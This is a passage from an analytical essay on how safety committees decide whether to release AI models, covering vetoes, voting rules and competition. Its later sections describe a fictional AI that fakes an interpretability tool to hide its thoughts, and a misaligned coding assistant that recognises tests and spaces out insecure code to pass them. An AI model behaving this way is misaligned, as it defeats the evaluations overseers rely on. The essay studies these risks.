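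The opponent needs time, skill and nearly the same access as the expert. An employee in this role may worry about angering the people who decide on their promotion.

Akkar and others have shown that giving the strictest member a veto can force the expert to provide better evidence. If four members of the example committee have a bar of 0.8 and the fifth has a bar of 0.95, majority rule leads to 86 unsafe releases. A veto for the fifth member cuts this to 18.

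This works only if the expert can produce evidence that meets the higher bar, which may be difficult. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each part. Several independent arguments for the same claim might make the bar easier to meet.

A veto also concentrates pressure on the person who holds it. If management can replace that person after an unwelcome decision, the effective standard for release is the one management will tolerate.

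The DeepMind reviewers recommend that people assess the evidence individually before they discuss it, so that the first opinion they hear does not shape their own. A committee could ask members to write down their votes and reasons before the discussion, then let them change their votes afterward.

Making the first vote final would often be a mistake, because members could no longer combine what they know. Ali and Bohren's *Should Straw Polls Be Banned?* also offers a theoretical argument against banning discussion. It considers a principal, such as a board, that appoints a committee whose members agree with one another but not with the principal. The principal gains nothing by preventing them from talking if the decision depends only on whether enough members vote in favor and the members settle on the equilibrium they like best. The principal can gain in some other cases, such as when the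 voting rule treats members differently.

Even when members can change them, written votes may make members too cautious, because they record whom to blame if a release goes wrong.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the development of superhuman AI, includes a committee much like the ones in these models. A company called OpenBrain has signs that its most capable system, Agent-4, is working against it. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4.

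Worried researchers argue for stopping. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down.

Adding members to such a committee could make the wrong decision more likely, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose Agent-4 is dangerous, but the evidence is so unclear that each member has only a 40% chance of voting to stop. If their votes are independent, a committee of five deciding by majority is right 32% of the time, and a committee of nine 27%.

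Letting any one of the nine members stop the use of Agent-4 would raise the chance of stopping it to 99%. But if each member had a 20% chance of voting to stop a harmless system, the committee would stop 87% of harmless systems. These figures also assume that members vote independently, which is doubtful because they all hear the same two briefings. If they all reacted the same way, adding members would make no difference.

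The 40% would rise if the members had a higher release bar or better evidence. In the second ending, the company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate copies of Agent-4 and ask them the same questions. The copies contradict one another, which helps expose what Agent-4 has been hiding. More people can help in a search like this even if they would not improve the vote. If each of ten investigators has an independent 10% chance of finding a problem, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%.

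In the first ending, Agent-4's successor controls most of the evidence the committee sees. It builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that works correctly in every trial but falsely reports that the successor's own thoughts are harmless. The scenario is fiction and does not show that this will happen, but it describes an expert that can fake evidence, which models of verifiable disclosure assume is impossible.

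### What the models leave out

Most of the economic models treat release as a single, final decision. Developers can release an AI model to a few customers first, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong unless they have published the files needed to run it. This reduces the harm from a false release only if developers notice the problem and act quickly. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues examine relies on the developer detecting a new kind of cyberattack and taking the AI model offline within seven days. They doubt that monitoring would always find such attacks in time. The developer would also lose money by taking the model offline.

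The expert and the committee meet again at the next release. An expert who exaggerates may lose the committee's trust, which gives the expert a reason to be honest if the committee later learns of mistakes. But members who often vote to hold releases may not be reappointed, and repeated contact can make members reluctant to challenge colleagues.

Competition can lower the release bar. Suppose a committee regards a false release as 19 times as bad as a false hold, but then learns that a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous AI model. If the committee now regards a false release as four times as bad, its bar falls from 0.95 to 0.8. In the example with p = 0.7, unsafe releases rise from 18 to 86. If every developer reasons this way, each may release a model that it would have held back if it had no competitors.

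Competition also affects whether a committee is better than a single leader. Decisions may vary more across companies when single leaders make them than when committees do. That variation is dangerous if one reckless developer can do more harm than a cautious one can prevent. It could be an advantage if most developers are heading for disaster and only an unusual decision would avoid it.

Some dangers are unknown to everyone, including the expert. Suppose 20 of the 200 unsafe AI models have a flaw that no known test or member can detect. Even if the committee could rule out every other flaw, an AI model would then have only a 97.6% chance of being safe. A committee that understood this and set its bar at 99% would never release anything, however good its procedures were.

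The AI model may also affect the evidence by behaving differently during tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. The paper's example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if it passes them all.

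Before testing, the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, so passing them all would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise tests will pass every one, so the chance would stay at 50%.

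Tests that the assistant cannot tell apart from real tasks would help, but less than the first calculation suggests. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 such tests, and that these tests catch all insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wants to write as much insecure code as possible after release, its best plan is to write it in about one in 1,001 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and an assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned. A committee that requires 95% confidence that the assistant is aligned should therefore not release it.
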